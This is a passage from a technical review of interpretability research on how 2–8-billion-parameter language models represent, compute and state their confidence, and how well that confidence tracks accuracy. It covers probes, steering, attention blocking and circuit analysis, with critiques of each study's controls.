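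The researchers asked each model to use at most one uncertainty phrase per sentence. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they sampled more responses to the same question and counted how many contradicted the sentence. If two of ten did, the confidence was 0.8. Internal confidence here therefore measures how consistent the model's outputs are. The value of "I think" for one model on one dataset was the average internal confidence across all the sentences that contained the phrase.

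The values carried over poorly from one dataset to another, so "probably" could mean one level of confidence on history questions and another on medical ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the value of a phrase differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by 0.16 on average within the same dataset, and by 0.29 on a different one. For Qwen3-8B, the errors were 0.10 and 0.15. Within each dataset, different phrases also had similar values, so "probably" might mean nearly the same as "I think", although the confidence in individual sentences usually covered the full range from 0 to 1.

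The order of the phrases appeared more stable, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Liu and Cohan counted the absence of any phrase as a phrase of its own. With it included, the average rank correlation between datasets was 0.79 for Qwen3-4B and 0.46 for Llama-3.1-8B. Without it, the correlations fell to 0.47 and 0.18. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, and its correlation stayed at about 0.78.

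Larger Qwen3 models used the phrases more consistently across datasets, but the phrases became less distinct from one another. Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt telling the model that it had good access to its own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this prompt brings a model's wording closer to what human readers would expect. In Liu and Cohan's tests, it moved the phrases' values closer together in all four models they tried it on, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

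## Correctness and stated confidence inside 7- and 8-billion-parameter models

A small model may state 95% confidence on nearly every question because it has no better estimate of its accuracy, or because it has one but doesn't use it in its answer. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for the second explanation. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on four datasets, MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. The hidden states predicted both how often a model would get a question right and what confidence it would state, but along two nearly perpendicular directions. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information needed to state its confidence accurately but doesn't use it when doing so.

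### Three prompts and two probes

The experiments used three prompts. The answer-only prompt asks the model to solve a problem and doesn't mention confidence. The confidence-only prompt asks it to rate, from 0 to 100, how sure it is that it could solve the problem, and tells it not to try. The joint prompt asks for both.

Miao and Ungar sampled 50 solutions to each question from the model and used the share that were correct as its empirical accuracy on that question, so 35 correct solutions give an accuracy of 0.70. This is a better target for a probe than a single right-or-wrong mark, which can't distinguish a question the model usually gets right from one it got right by luck. The estimate is still noisy, and if the model solves a problem half the time, it will typically be off by about 7 percentage points.

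The probes were ridge regressions. For each question q, with hidden state h and target y (either the empirical accuracy or the stated confidence), the regression looks for weights w and a constant b that minimise

Σ_q (y_q − w·h_q − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a regression on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states, which have 3,584 numbers each, could fit noise in the training questions. The weight vector w is the probe's direction, and w·h is the probe's reading for a question.

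In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B (the model before chat training), the accuracy probe's reading correlated with empirical accuracy at r = 0.80. On test questions, the accuracy probe had an R² of 0.55, meaning it explained 55% of the variation between questions, and the stated-confidence probe had an R² of 0.85. Stated confidence is probably easier to predict because the model is about to write it, whereas the accuracy probe reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written a solution.

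The hidden states of other small models also predict accuracy better than their stated confidence does, at least on trivia. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports Brier scores on TriviaQA of 0.110 for a probe and 0.272 for stated confidence with Olmo-3-7B, and 0.116 and 0.246 with Qwen3-8B. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the gap shrinks to 0.008 for both models (0.036 and 0.044 for Olmo, 0.038 and 0.046 for Qwen).

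A probe that predicts a model's accuracy well doesn't show that the model has an estimate of its own accuracy, because the probe might only detect which questions look hard.

### What a cosine near zero can show

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the accuracy and stated-confidence probes in Qwen2.5-7B stayed below 0.04. Miao and Ungar take this as evidence that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence separately.

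Random directions would give much the same result. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives, as a baseline, that the cosine between two random directions in m dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√m. With 3,584 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.017, so about 98% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.04 and 0.04. For 28 independent random pairs, one for each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, all 28 cosines would fall in that range about 62% of the time. The low cosine therefore shows that the two probes found different directions, but not that the model represents the two quantities separately.

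A second problem is that orthogonal probes can give correlated readings. Suppose one probe reads only the first number in the hidden state and another reads only the second. Their directions are exactly orthogonal. If the two numbers rise and fall together across questions with a correlation of 0.8, the two readings also correlate at 0.8. In general, for probes w₁ and w₂ and hidden states with covariance matrix Σ, the correlation between the readings is

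w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

This equals the ordinary cosine only if the hidden states vary equally in every direction, which is far from true. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden states of a 70-billion-parameter Llama have 8,192 dimensions but vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in one subject area and tested them in others. The formula above, which they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity, almost perfectly predicted how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine was a much worse predictor (R² = 0.56).

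Ying and colleagues also trained a probe, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions were orthogonal to one another, and each separated true from false statements well in every area tested. So orthogonal directions can carry information about the same property.

### What the appendix adds

Miao and Ungar recognized part of this problem and ran four more analyses. They compressed the hidden states to 200 dimensions, which kept over 96% of the variation, and extracted ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence from the same states.

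Miao and Ungar first measured the angles between the two sets of directions. The average angle was between 76.0° and 79.6° depending on the layer, against 79.1° for random sets of the same size, so in most layers the angles look random. The closest pair was 56.8° apart in layer 3 and more than 62° apart in later layers. Miao and Ungar say this rules out hidden shared structure, but the closest pair in random sets of this size would typically be in the high 60s, so the two sets seem to be slightly closer than chance in at least some layers.

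The most relevant of the four is canonical correlation analysis, which takes five directions from each set and finds the combinations whose readings correlate most strongly. It uses the readings themselves, so it deals with the objection about correlated hidden states. The maximum correlation was between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers, and the highest in any layer was 0.40. If each set of five includes the direction that predicts best by itself, the readings of the two main probes can't correlate more strongly than these maximums, so the probes are clearly different measurements, though not necessarily independent.

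In the removal test, Miao and Ungar deleted all ten directions for either accuracy or stated confidence, then retrained the probe for the other. The stated-confidence probe kept 96–99% of its R². The accuracy probe kept 72–96%, depending on the layer. Deleting a quantity's own ten directions brought its R² to about zero, which confirms that the deletion works.

Finally, they tried to predict accuracy from the directions for stated confidence, and stated confidence from the directions for accuracy. This explained at most 5.6% of the variation, and usually less than 3%. However, the accuracy directions uniquely explained 17–28% of the variation in accuracy, so the accuracy probes in the appendix captured much less than the 55% in the main result. There may be overlap in the variation they missed.

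A direct control would apply both probes to the same hidden states on new questions and report the correlation between their readings. It would compare that correlation with the one obtained after shuffling the training labels, and with the correlation between the model's actual accuracy and its actual stated confidence. Two perfect probes would reproduce this last correlation exactly, so if a model's stated confidence hardly follows its accuracy, the readings will hardly correlate either, however the model stores the information. Much of the apparent separation could then reflect the weak relationship between stated confidence and accuracy.

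That is a real possibility for this family of models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found a correlation of only 0.086 between stated confidence and a probe's output. The probe predicted whether ten sampled answers would agree, not whether they would be correct, so the figure is only a rough guide to what Miao and Ungar would find.

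An intervention could test whether a model represents correctness and stated confidence separately more directly than any correlation could. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes an intervention on Gemma 4 31B, a larger model. It takes one steering vector for stated confidence and one for token probability, removes from each the part it shares with the other, and steers with what remains. The same procedure could be applied to vectors for accuracy and stated confidence in a 7-billion-parameter model. If steering with what remains of the accuracy vector changed the model's answers or its willingness to answer, while steering with what remains of the stated-confidence vector changed only the confidence it reported, that would be good evidence for two separate representations.

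### Asking for the answer and the confidence together

The joint prompt changed the relationship between accuracy and stated confidence. Here Miao and Ungar used contrast directions, which are differences between average hidden states. One direction was high-accuracy questions minus low-accuracy ones, and the other was high stated confidence minus low. The cosine between the two directions was +0.26 with separate prompts and −0.63 with the joint prompt, so with the joint prompt, moving towards higher stated confidence meant moving partly towards lower accuracy. Miao and Ungar call this the "Reasoning Contamination Effect" and suggest that the model treats the effort of working on a hard problem as a sign that it is making progress.

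The cosine of +0.26 does not fit well with the claim of orthogonality. Regression weights and contrast directions can differ a great deal on the same data, because a regression accounts for how the hidden states vary and a difference of averages does not. Contrast directions also tend to lie along the few directions in which hidden states vary most, so two unrelated ones can have a sizeable cosine by chance. Both +0.26 and −0.63 therefore need a baseline from shuffled labels, though the change of sign is still striking.

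The experiment doesn't fully support the name of the effect, though. The joint prompt requests a confidence rating first and then a solution, so a model that follows it writes the rating before any reasoning. Whatever changed the directions was already present when the model read the request for both. It could be preparation for solving the problem, or just the different wording. Testing a prompt that requests the solution first would help separate these explanations.

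Cacioli looked for the effect in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Longer reasoning tended to come with lower stated confidence (a rank correlation of −0.41, or −0.36 after controlling for question difficulty). Cacioli considers this consistent with reasoning contamination, but also with the simpler account that hard questions need more text and get lower confidence. The simpler account fits better because, under Miao and Ungar's explanation, effort should raise confidence on hard problems.

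Wording alone can change a model's stated confidence a lot. Ghosh and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer loses two points. The number and the label correlated at only 0.126, and the number and the choice at −0.069. In more than a quarter of the cases where a model had stated 90 or higher, it then chose to pass. A direction that predicts the number for one prompt may therefore be little help in predicting how the model expresses confidence in other ways.

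### Steering the stated number

Miao and Ungar next tried to change the stated confidence directly. They needed a vector that separated high from low confidence but not easy from hard questions, so they held difficulty constant by comparing hidden states within each problem. They presented each problem once with no note and once with each of ten notes, including one that told the model to assume it was probably wrong and another that told it to trust its reasoning. For each problem, they took the difference between the hidden states that went with high and low stated confidence, then averaged these differences over all problems.

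The wording of the notes does not cancel out, so the vector could partly represent an instruction to be modest or bold. Steering would then work like a hidden prompt rather than adjust the model's own assessment.

Adding the vector raised stated confidence, and subtracting the vector lowered it. A vector made from MATH also worked on the other three datasets, and vectors from the base models worked on the chat versions. Across the strengths tested, average stated confidence ranged from 11.4% to 95.8% for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 37.6% to 90.2% for Mistral-7B.

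Pushing every question by the same amount can't fix a model that is overconfident on some questions and about right on others. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) steered two models, one of them Qwen2.5-3B, away from a direction associated with overconfidence. In most settings, calibration was best at a moderate strength and then levelled off or got worse. Miao and Ungar therefore chose a strength for each question:

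1. The accuracy probe reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and estimates the chance of success. Isotonic regression, fitted on separate questions, corrects the estimate.
2. On those separate questions, the researchers steer with strengths from −2 to +2 in steps of 0.1 and record the average stated confidence at each strength. This gives a curve from strength to confidence.
3. For a new question, they read the curve backwards to find the strength that should produce the estimated chance of success. If the probe estimates 40%, they use the strength at which the model states 40% on average.
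4. They run the confidence-only prompt 50 times with that strength and average the stated numbers.

The table shows the resulting ECE on MATH, in percentage points. SteerConf is an earlier method that combines answers to cautiously and confidently worded prompts.

| Model | As stated | SteerConf | Steered per question | Reduction from "as stated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
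| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar describe the improvement as 4 to 7 times, but their figures give a range of 3.4 to 10.6. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on individual questions also fell, from 20–40 points to 9–12. Their Brier scores fell to between 0.021 and 0.035. These look much better than the scores in other papers, probably because Miao and Ungar compare confidence with the success rate over 50 attempts instead of with single outcomes. On a question that a model gets right 60% of the time, a stated confidence of 60% scores 0 by their method and 0.24 by the usual one.

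These results would be easier to judge against two baselines. The first is the probe's corrected estimate by itself, since anyone who can steer the model can also read the probe and report its number without 50 extra runs. The second is the ordinary stated confidence after Platt scaling on the same marked questions, which might reduce ECE as much. Unlike Platt scaling, steering could also improve discrimination, because it uses information from the probe. An AUROC for each method would show by how much.

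The method also depends on the probe staying accurate in new situations. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained an accuracy probe on the first answers of Qwen2.5-7B's chat version and left the probe unchanged as the conversation continued. When the model was asked to answer again and was still wrong, the probe's estimate of accuracy rose for 79 of 80 questions. On questions not used to train the probe, the pattern held for this model and partly for Llama-3-8B, but not for four other models. Where it holds, steering the model towards the probe's estimate would make it state more confidence in a mistake it had just repeated.

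It is also unclear whether the model normally uses the information the probe reads. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, Ying and colleagues found that their most general truth direction identified true statements very well, but steering along it slightly weakened the model's preference for right answers. Miao and Ungar show that researchers can connect an accuracy estimate to the model's stated confidence from outside the model. It is not known whether the model has such a connection that fails or never had one.

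### Small models that read images

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared stated confidence with internal confidence, measured as the average probability of the tokens in the answer. The study tested two models of about 2 billion parameters that take images as input. The models had to identify the dish in a photograph from four options. Ferdous used 100 photographs in their original form and with six kinds of damage, such as blur, glare and low light, at three levels each, for a total of 19 conditions and 1,900 answers per model.

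Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged 87–90% in every condition, even in severe low light, where its accuracy was 22%. The example in the prompt had a confidence of 85, which may have encouraged such numbers. The other model, SmolVLM, gave a readable number in one of 15 trial attempts, so Ferdous measured only its token probability.

On undamaged photographs, Qwen2-VL-2B's token probability had an AUROC of 0.92 and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49. But the model got only one of the 100 photographs wrong, so both scores depend on that error. The 0.92 means only that the wrong answer had a lower token probability than about 91 of the 99 right ones. The model also made one error under mild JPEG compression, where its stated confidence had an AUROC of 1.00. Ferdous warns against trusting the 1.00 because it is based on so few errors, and the 0.92 is unreliable for the same reason.

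| Condition (Qwen2-VL-2B) | Errors in about 100 | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The conditions with 7 to 13 errors are better evidence, and in them token probability consistently outperformed stated confidence. More than half of the model's roughly 143 errors came in severe low light, where stated confidence did slightly better, though the difference is well within the margin of error. Token probability barely fell as the photographs darkened, so a system that relied on it would have accepted most of these wrong answers. SmolVLM had the same problem, with an accuracy of 42% and an AUROC of 0.54. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before passing the image to the model.

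The model was slightly underconfident on undamaged photographs, stating about 90% confidence when it was right 99% of the time, so recalibration with a fitted temperature of 0.5 raised its confidence. The same correction made calibration worse in severe low light, increasing the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

Ferdous measured token probability while the model was generating its answer. In all 20 of Kim and Kang's combinations of text model and dataset, measuring at that point gave better rankings than measuring from the question alone. Part of token probability's advantage over stated confidence may therefore come from how Ferdous measured it. Still, stated confidence is also weak in models other than these two. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that vision-language models' stated confidence responds too little to the content of their reasoning. A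 model can write that it should recheck, reach a wrong answer and still report high confidence. Training meant to improve calibration sometimes made this worse.

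## When and from what a stated confidence is computed

A model could compute its stated confidence when the prompt asks for it, or earlier, as part of answering. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) intervened on hidden states to find out which. They also asked whether stated confidence is just a readout of token probabilities. They ran most of the experiments on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which is about twice the size of the largest models considered small, and repeated some on Qwen2.5-7B.

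### Two hypotheses and two tokens

The prompt contains a trivia question, the model's earlier answer and a newline, followed by instructions to rate the answer with one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering ten percentage points. It ends with "Confidence:", and the model then writes the label. Gemma answered 77% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

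In these models, a token can receive information only from earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the newline after the answer cannot depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. The hidden state at the final colon can depend on the whole prompt.

Under the on-demand hypothesis ("just-in-time" in the paper), the newline may hold information about the answer but no confidence estimate. The model computes the rating at the final colon by attending to the question and answer. Under the stored hypothesis ("cached retrieval"), the model forms an estimate once the answer is complete, stores it at the newline and later passes it to the colon. Both hypotheses predict that interventions at the colon will change the rating, because the model generates it from that position. Only the stored hypothesis predicts that interventions at the newline will have effects in earlier layers than those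 at the colon.

| Intervention | If on demand | If stored | Result in Gemma (62 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer at the newline | No effect | Rating moves | Rating moves, most at layers 21–25 (30–35 at the colon) |
| Corrupt the answer, then restore the newline | No recovery | Recovery | Partial recovery, peak at layer 25 |
| Replace the newline's state with an average | No effect | Disruption | Partial disruption, peak at layer 25 |
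| Swap newline states between questions | No shift towards the donor's rating | Shift towards it | Shift towards it, peak at layer 26 |
| Stop the colon from attending to question and answer | Large disruption | Little effect | Little effect |

To build a steering vector, Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for 25 answers rated "No chance" from the average for 25 rated "Almost certain". All 50 answers were right, so the vector can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the vector at the newline raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The same procedure had no effect one token later, or at the colon where the model begins to produce the answer.

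The stronger of the two main pushes moved hidden states outside their natural range of variation, although the researchers report that their interventions kept them within it. By the researchers' own figures, the pushed states had a cosine of 0.992 to 0.994 with the originals, while 90% of natural pairs fall between 0.998 and 1. The control is more reassuring, since a push of similar size one token later had no effect.

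The patching experiment replaced the answer's tokens with averages taken from other answers, which reduced high ratings to the lowest label. Restoring the newline's original state at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, compared with −1% for the next token. Restoring the colon's state in late layers recovered nearly all of it, but that would happen under either hypothesis.

These results do not rule out that the newline holds a summary of the answer, from which the model computes its confidence later. The swap tests this by moving a newline state from one question to another. When the donor question had a low rating and the recipient a high one, the recipient's rating fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect. A summary of another answer would probably not produce this pattern. However, the newline could still carry something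 that usually accompanies low confidence, such as an obscure topic, rather than a judgement of the answer itself.

It is also unclear how automatic the estimate is. The prompt opens by telling the model that it will see an answer it gave before, which suggests a review even before the newline. Interventions on an ordinary question and answer without this opening would be a cleaner test.

### How much passes through the newline

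Attention blocking stops one token from attending directly to another. With the ten-label prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking its attention to an irrelevant token. This counts against the on-demand hypothesis, but blocking the colon's attention to the newline had no effect either.

Kumaran and colleagues suspected that the instructions, which were more than a hundred tokens long, were relaying the information, so they wrote a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. With this prompt, stopping the colon from reading the newline changed about 21% of the ratings, with the largest effect at layers 30–36. Stopping the newline from reading the answer changed about 20%, mostly at layers 22–28. These results are consistent with information passing from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

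The same experiments show that much of the information takes another route. With the long prompt, preventing all later tokens from reading the answer changed 70% of the ratings. Letting only the newline read it lowered this to 40%. Preventing all later tokens from reading the newline changed only 20%. Some of the information probably went from the answer to the instruction tokens, which come after the request for a rating. Any evaluation at those tokens would happen on demand, and blocking only the colon doesn't rule it out. The researchers call storage the dominant route, though not the only one, but their figures are better evidence that this route exists than that it dominates.

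### More than token probability

To test whether the rating just reflects token probabilities, Kumaran and colleagues used variance partitioning. They fitted one regression that predicts Gemma's stated confidence from the probabilities of its answer tokens, and another that also uses the newline's hidden state. The difference in R² is the share of variation that only the hidden state explains:

R²(hidden state alone) = R²(both) − R²(token probabilities)

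The average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted stated confidence with an R² of 0.084. Adding the minimum, maximum, variance, first and last of the token log-probabilities raised R² only to 0.100. Adding the hidden state from layer 40 raised it by another 0.38. That increase may be an underestimate, because a regression with a different penalty on large weights explained about 75% of the variation in stated confidence from the hidden state at the newline.

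Gemma's stated confidence isn't a simple readout of its token probabilities. The paper also suggests that it reflects "a richer evaluation of question-answer fit". The partitioning alone doesn't show this, because the extra 0.38 is variation in the rating that may be unrelated to whether the answer is right. The average token probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the rating did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71.

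A follow-up gives stronger support for the view that stated confidence reflects an evaluation of the answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether each was correct. Gemma rejected 32% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones. Among the wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.74), while token probability was no better than guessing (0.48). Stated confidence therefore shares information with a later judgement that partly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

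The newline is less essential to that judgement. Replacing its state with an average did not affect error detection at any layer, whereas replacing the state of the answer's last token severely disrupted it. Replacing both did more damage in some middle layers than replacing the last answer token alone, so the two tokens probably carry overlapping information.

### The repeat on Qwen2.5-7B

Kumaran and colleagues repeated steering, patching, noising (replacing a state with an average) and swapping on the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, with 150 to 300 questions per experiment or condition. The model's confidence ratings had an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.65. As in Gemma, interventions had larger effects at the newline and colon than at the control token, and the effects at the colon appeared in later layers. The effects were similar in size to those in Gemma, except that steering had a weaker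 effect.

The steering vector may be part of the reason. Because of how Qwen's ratings were distributed, the researchers contrasted answers rated "Likely" (60–70%) with answers rated "Unlikely" (30–40%). For Gemma, they could contrast answers from the two ends of the scale.

They report attention blocking and variance partitioning only for Gemma. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they have good evidence that the newline affects the rating, but no direct test of the route or of the claim about token probabilities. The follow-up on error detection provides some of the missing evidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the newline predicted whether the model would accept its own answer with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.86 for token probability, stated confidence and actual correctness combined. Among wrong answers only, the probe scored 0.92, compared with 0.65 for token probability and stated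 confidence combined.

Kumaran and colleagues also report that a probe at the newline predicts whether a second attempt will succeed. For Qwen, the main text gives the probe an AUROC of 0.774 against a baseline of 0.568, but the appendix gives a baseline of 0.719 for the same errors. Among the errors where Qwen changed its answer, the probe scored 0.679 and the baseline 0.575, a real but modest advantage.

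### Circuits that raise the number

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. *Wired for Overconfidence*, from April 2026, looked for circuits that inflate stated confidence in the chat versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with a partial repeat on Qwen2.5-7B. The models answered a question and then rated their answer from 0 to 99. The procedure had four steps:

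1. Take a wrong answer and replace it with the right one, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.
2. Measure the preference for high ratings as the average logit for six high numbers (70 to 99) minus the average for six low ones (0 to 30).
3. Keep the questions on which the replacement sharply lowered this preference.
4. On those questions, estimate how much each connection contributes to the drop, then check the estimate by removing connections and components.

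The top 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, reproduced at least 70% of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high numbers. The main components in Qwen2.5-3B were feed-forward networks in the last third of the layers. Most of the top ten components in each model recurred across datasets.

Weakening these components reduced overconfidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the best setting lowered ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.647 to 0.068 for Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary Platt scaling did better in all four comparisons, so the intervention is useful as evidence about the mechanism.

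The researchers tried other replacements with Qwen2.5-3B to test whether the circuit responds to correctness. One question was about Henry Feilden's occupation, which the model had given as "architect". The table gives the average change over all the questions used.

| Replacement | Example | Change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | "politician" | −8.50 |
| Right answer, other wording | "political leader" | −8.24 |
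| Plausible wrong answer | "priest" | −7.71 |
| Unrelated text of similar length | "board game" | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount whatever replaced the model's answer. The paper concludes that the circuit's output reflects confidence in the answer the model gave and depends little on whether that answer was true.

The selection of questions limits this conclusion. Step 3 kept only errors that the model rated more highly than the right answer. A model that has learned that Feilden was an architect should doubt both "politician" and "priest" if it evaluates answers sensibly against what it has learned. The researchers set aside the questions on which the right answer raised confidence. The circuit they found using those questions shared none of its top ten components with the first circuit's top ten. If these models have a mechanism that recognises right answers, those questions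 are the natural place to look for it.

### Confidence as a cause of abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's internal estimate of confidence also affects its decision to answer or abstain. They used four models, none of them small: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek.

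The models first answered 1,000 four-option questions adapted from SimpleQA, a hard factual test, and rated their confidence in each answer in a separate run with the same ten labels. The researchers then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. They computed calibrated confidence, the token probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. In all four models, calibrated and stated confidence from the first round each helped predict which questions the model would later abstain on, after accounting for the other.

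To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma towards low or high confidence. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time under the strongest push towards high confidence. In a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among possible routes, changes in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and changes in the rule that turns confidence into a decision accounted for 26%.

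The way they built the steering vector weakens this evidence. They contrasted questions where Gemma gave its best answer a much higher probability than the abstention option with questions where the two probabilities were close. The vector therefore partly represents a preference for abstaining, so one would expect steering with it to change how often Gemma abstains. The mediation analysis has a similar problem because its measure of confidence includes the probability of the abstention option, and Gemma abstains when that option is the most probable. A vector taken from the first round, when Gemma couldn't abstain, would better separate confidence from the decision to abstain.

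The models also weighted their confidence in ways their instructions didn't call for. In another test, they were supposed to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold given in the prompt. When GPT-4o's calibrated confidence was 80% and the threshold was about 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer, although it should have answered under those instructions.

Hidden states from Gemma's first round contained far more information about confidence than about correctness. At the last token before the answer, they explained stated confidence with an R² of 0.39 and calibrated confidence with an R² of 0.58. A probe for correctness at the same token had an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.63 for calibrated confidence and 0.53 for stated confidence. The information that the correctness probe added to the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention (0.51). In Gemma, at least,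 a signal can be closely tied to the decision to answer but only weakly related to whether the answer is right.

In the TriviaQA experiments, by contrast, the token before the answer held little information about the rating, and intervening there had no effect. The difference probably comes from the format, because a multiple-choice prompt already contains every possible answer.

### Comparing the two accounts

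Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as sophisticated self-evaluation, while *Wired for Overconfidence* describes a circuit that hardly responds to correctness. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the contrast.

| | Stored self-evaluation | Inflation circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 3 27B, partly Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, partly Qwen2.5-7B |
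| Version | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
| Questions | Mainly TriviaQA | PopQA, MMLU and NQOpen |
| Rating | Mainly ten labels | Number from 0 to 99 |
| Answers studied | Right and wrong | Selected wrong answers |
| Main tokens | After the answer and before the rating | Before the rating |
| Main measures | Change in rating, variation explained | Preference for high numbers, ECE, Brier score |

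All of these models were instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning can't explain the disagreement. It could matter for a comparison with Miao and Ungar, who found separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence mainly in base models. But their models gave ratings without answering first, so the result isn't direct evidence about what a model stores after answering.

Model size may contribute, but the questions and rating scale seem to matter a great deal. Qwen2.5-7B, which both studies tested, had an ECE of 0.06 on TriviaQA using labels and 0.647 on PopQA using numbers. Gemma's discrimination also varied between tests. With the same ten labels, its AUROC was 0.71 on TriviaQA but 0.53, close to guessing, on the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA.

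The experiments that replaced answers give the clearest comparison. In the error-detection study, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma wrong answers to 1,929 TriviaQA questions. Its average confidence was 31% for plausible answers, 12% for clearly wrong answers on the right topic and 6% for answers to unrelated questions. In Qwen2.5-3B, plausible and unrelated replacements lowered the preference for high ratings about equally. But Gemma evidently knew most of the answers, since 83–89% of its corrections were right, whereas the Qwen2.5-3B experiment used only questions the model had got wrong.

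Both results would follow if the rating reflects how well an answer fits what the model has learned. The rating would then separate right answers from wrong ones except where the model has learned something false, in which case it would give high confidence to its own mistake and low confidence to the correct answer. This would be self-evaluation, but it would miss errors that come from what the model has wrongly learned.

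The two mechanisms could also operate in sequence. The newline could hold an estimate that ranks answers fairly well, and late layers at the final token could then push every rating upwards. This would raise ECE and leave AUROC much the same. *Wired for Overconfidence* reports ECE and Brier scores but no AUROC, so its results can't show whether this happens. Researchers could test it in Qwen2.5-7B, the obvious choice of model, by weakening the inflation circuit while swapping newline states between questions, using both right and wrong answers, to see whether the circuit changes the level of confidence and the newline changes the ranking.

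## Whether a probe reads the model or the question

As Kadavath and colleagues warned, a probe that predicts a model's errors may have learned only which questions are hard. It could rely on the topic, wording or date without detecting anything about what the model knows. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested for this in three instruction-tuned models: Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Kazei measured how much better a probe did than classifiers given only the question.

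### Well-known, obscure and recent facts

Kazei's question set, ConfabQA, has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 concern well-known facts, 153 concern obscure ones, and 488 concern events after the training cutoff. If the set had only well-known and recent questions, "answered correctly" and "old" would be nearly the same label. The obscure questions weaken that link, because their answers probably appeared in the training data but small models often get them wrong. For example, Qwen3-1.7B confidently gives the wrong name when asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars (Rod Steiger).

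Qwen3-1.7B got 62% of the well-known questions right, 33% of the obscure ones and 19% of the recent ones. Altogether it gave 235 right answers and 402 wrong ones. It also refused 147 times, always on recent questions and usually with an opening like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

Llama's results show how accurate the shortcut can be. Llama answered 81% of the older questions correctly but only one of the 488 recent ones. A rule that predicts success on every older question and failure on every recent one would be correct 93% of the time. The probe on Llama's hidden states scored 94.3%.

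Kazei took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything. For each layer, Kazei compressed the states to 16 dimensions and trained a logistic regression on four fifths of the questions, then scored it on the rest, rotating through all five parts. Four baselines used the same labels and the same splits but saw only the question:

1. The words and word pairs in it.
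2. Simple features, such as its length, the number of capitalised words and any year it mentions.
3. Those features plus the subject area.
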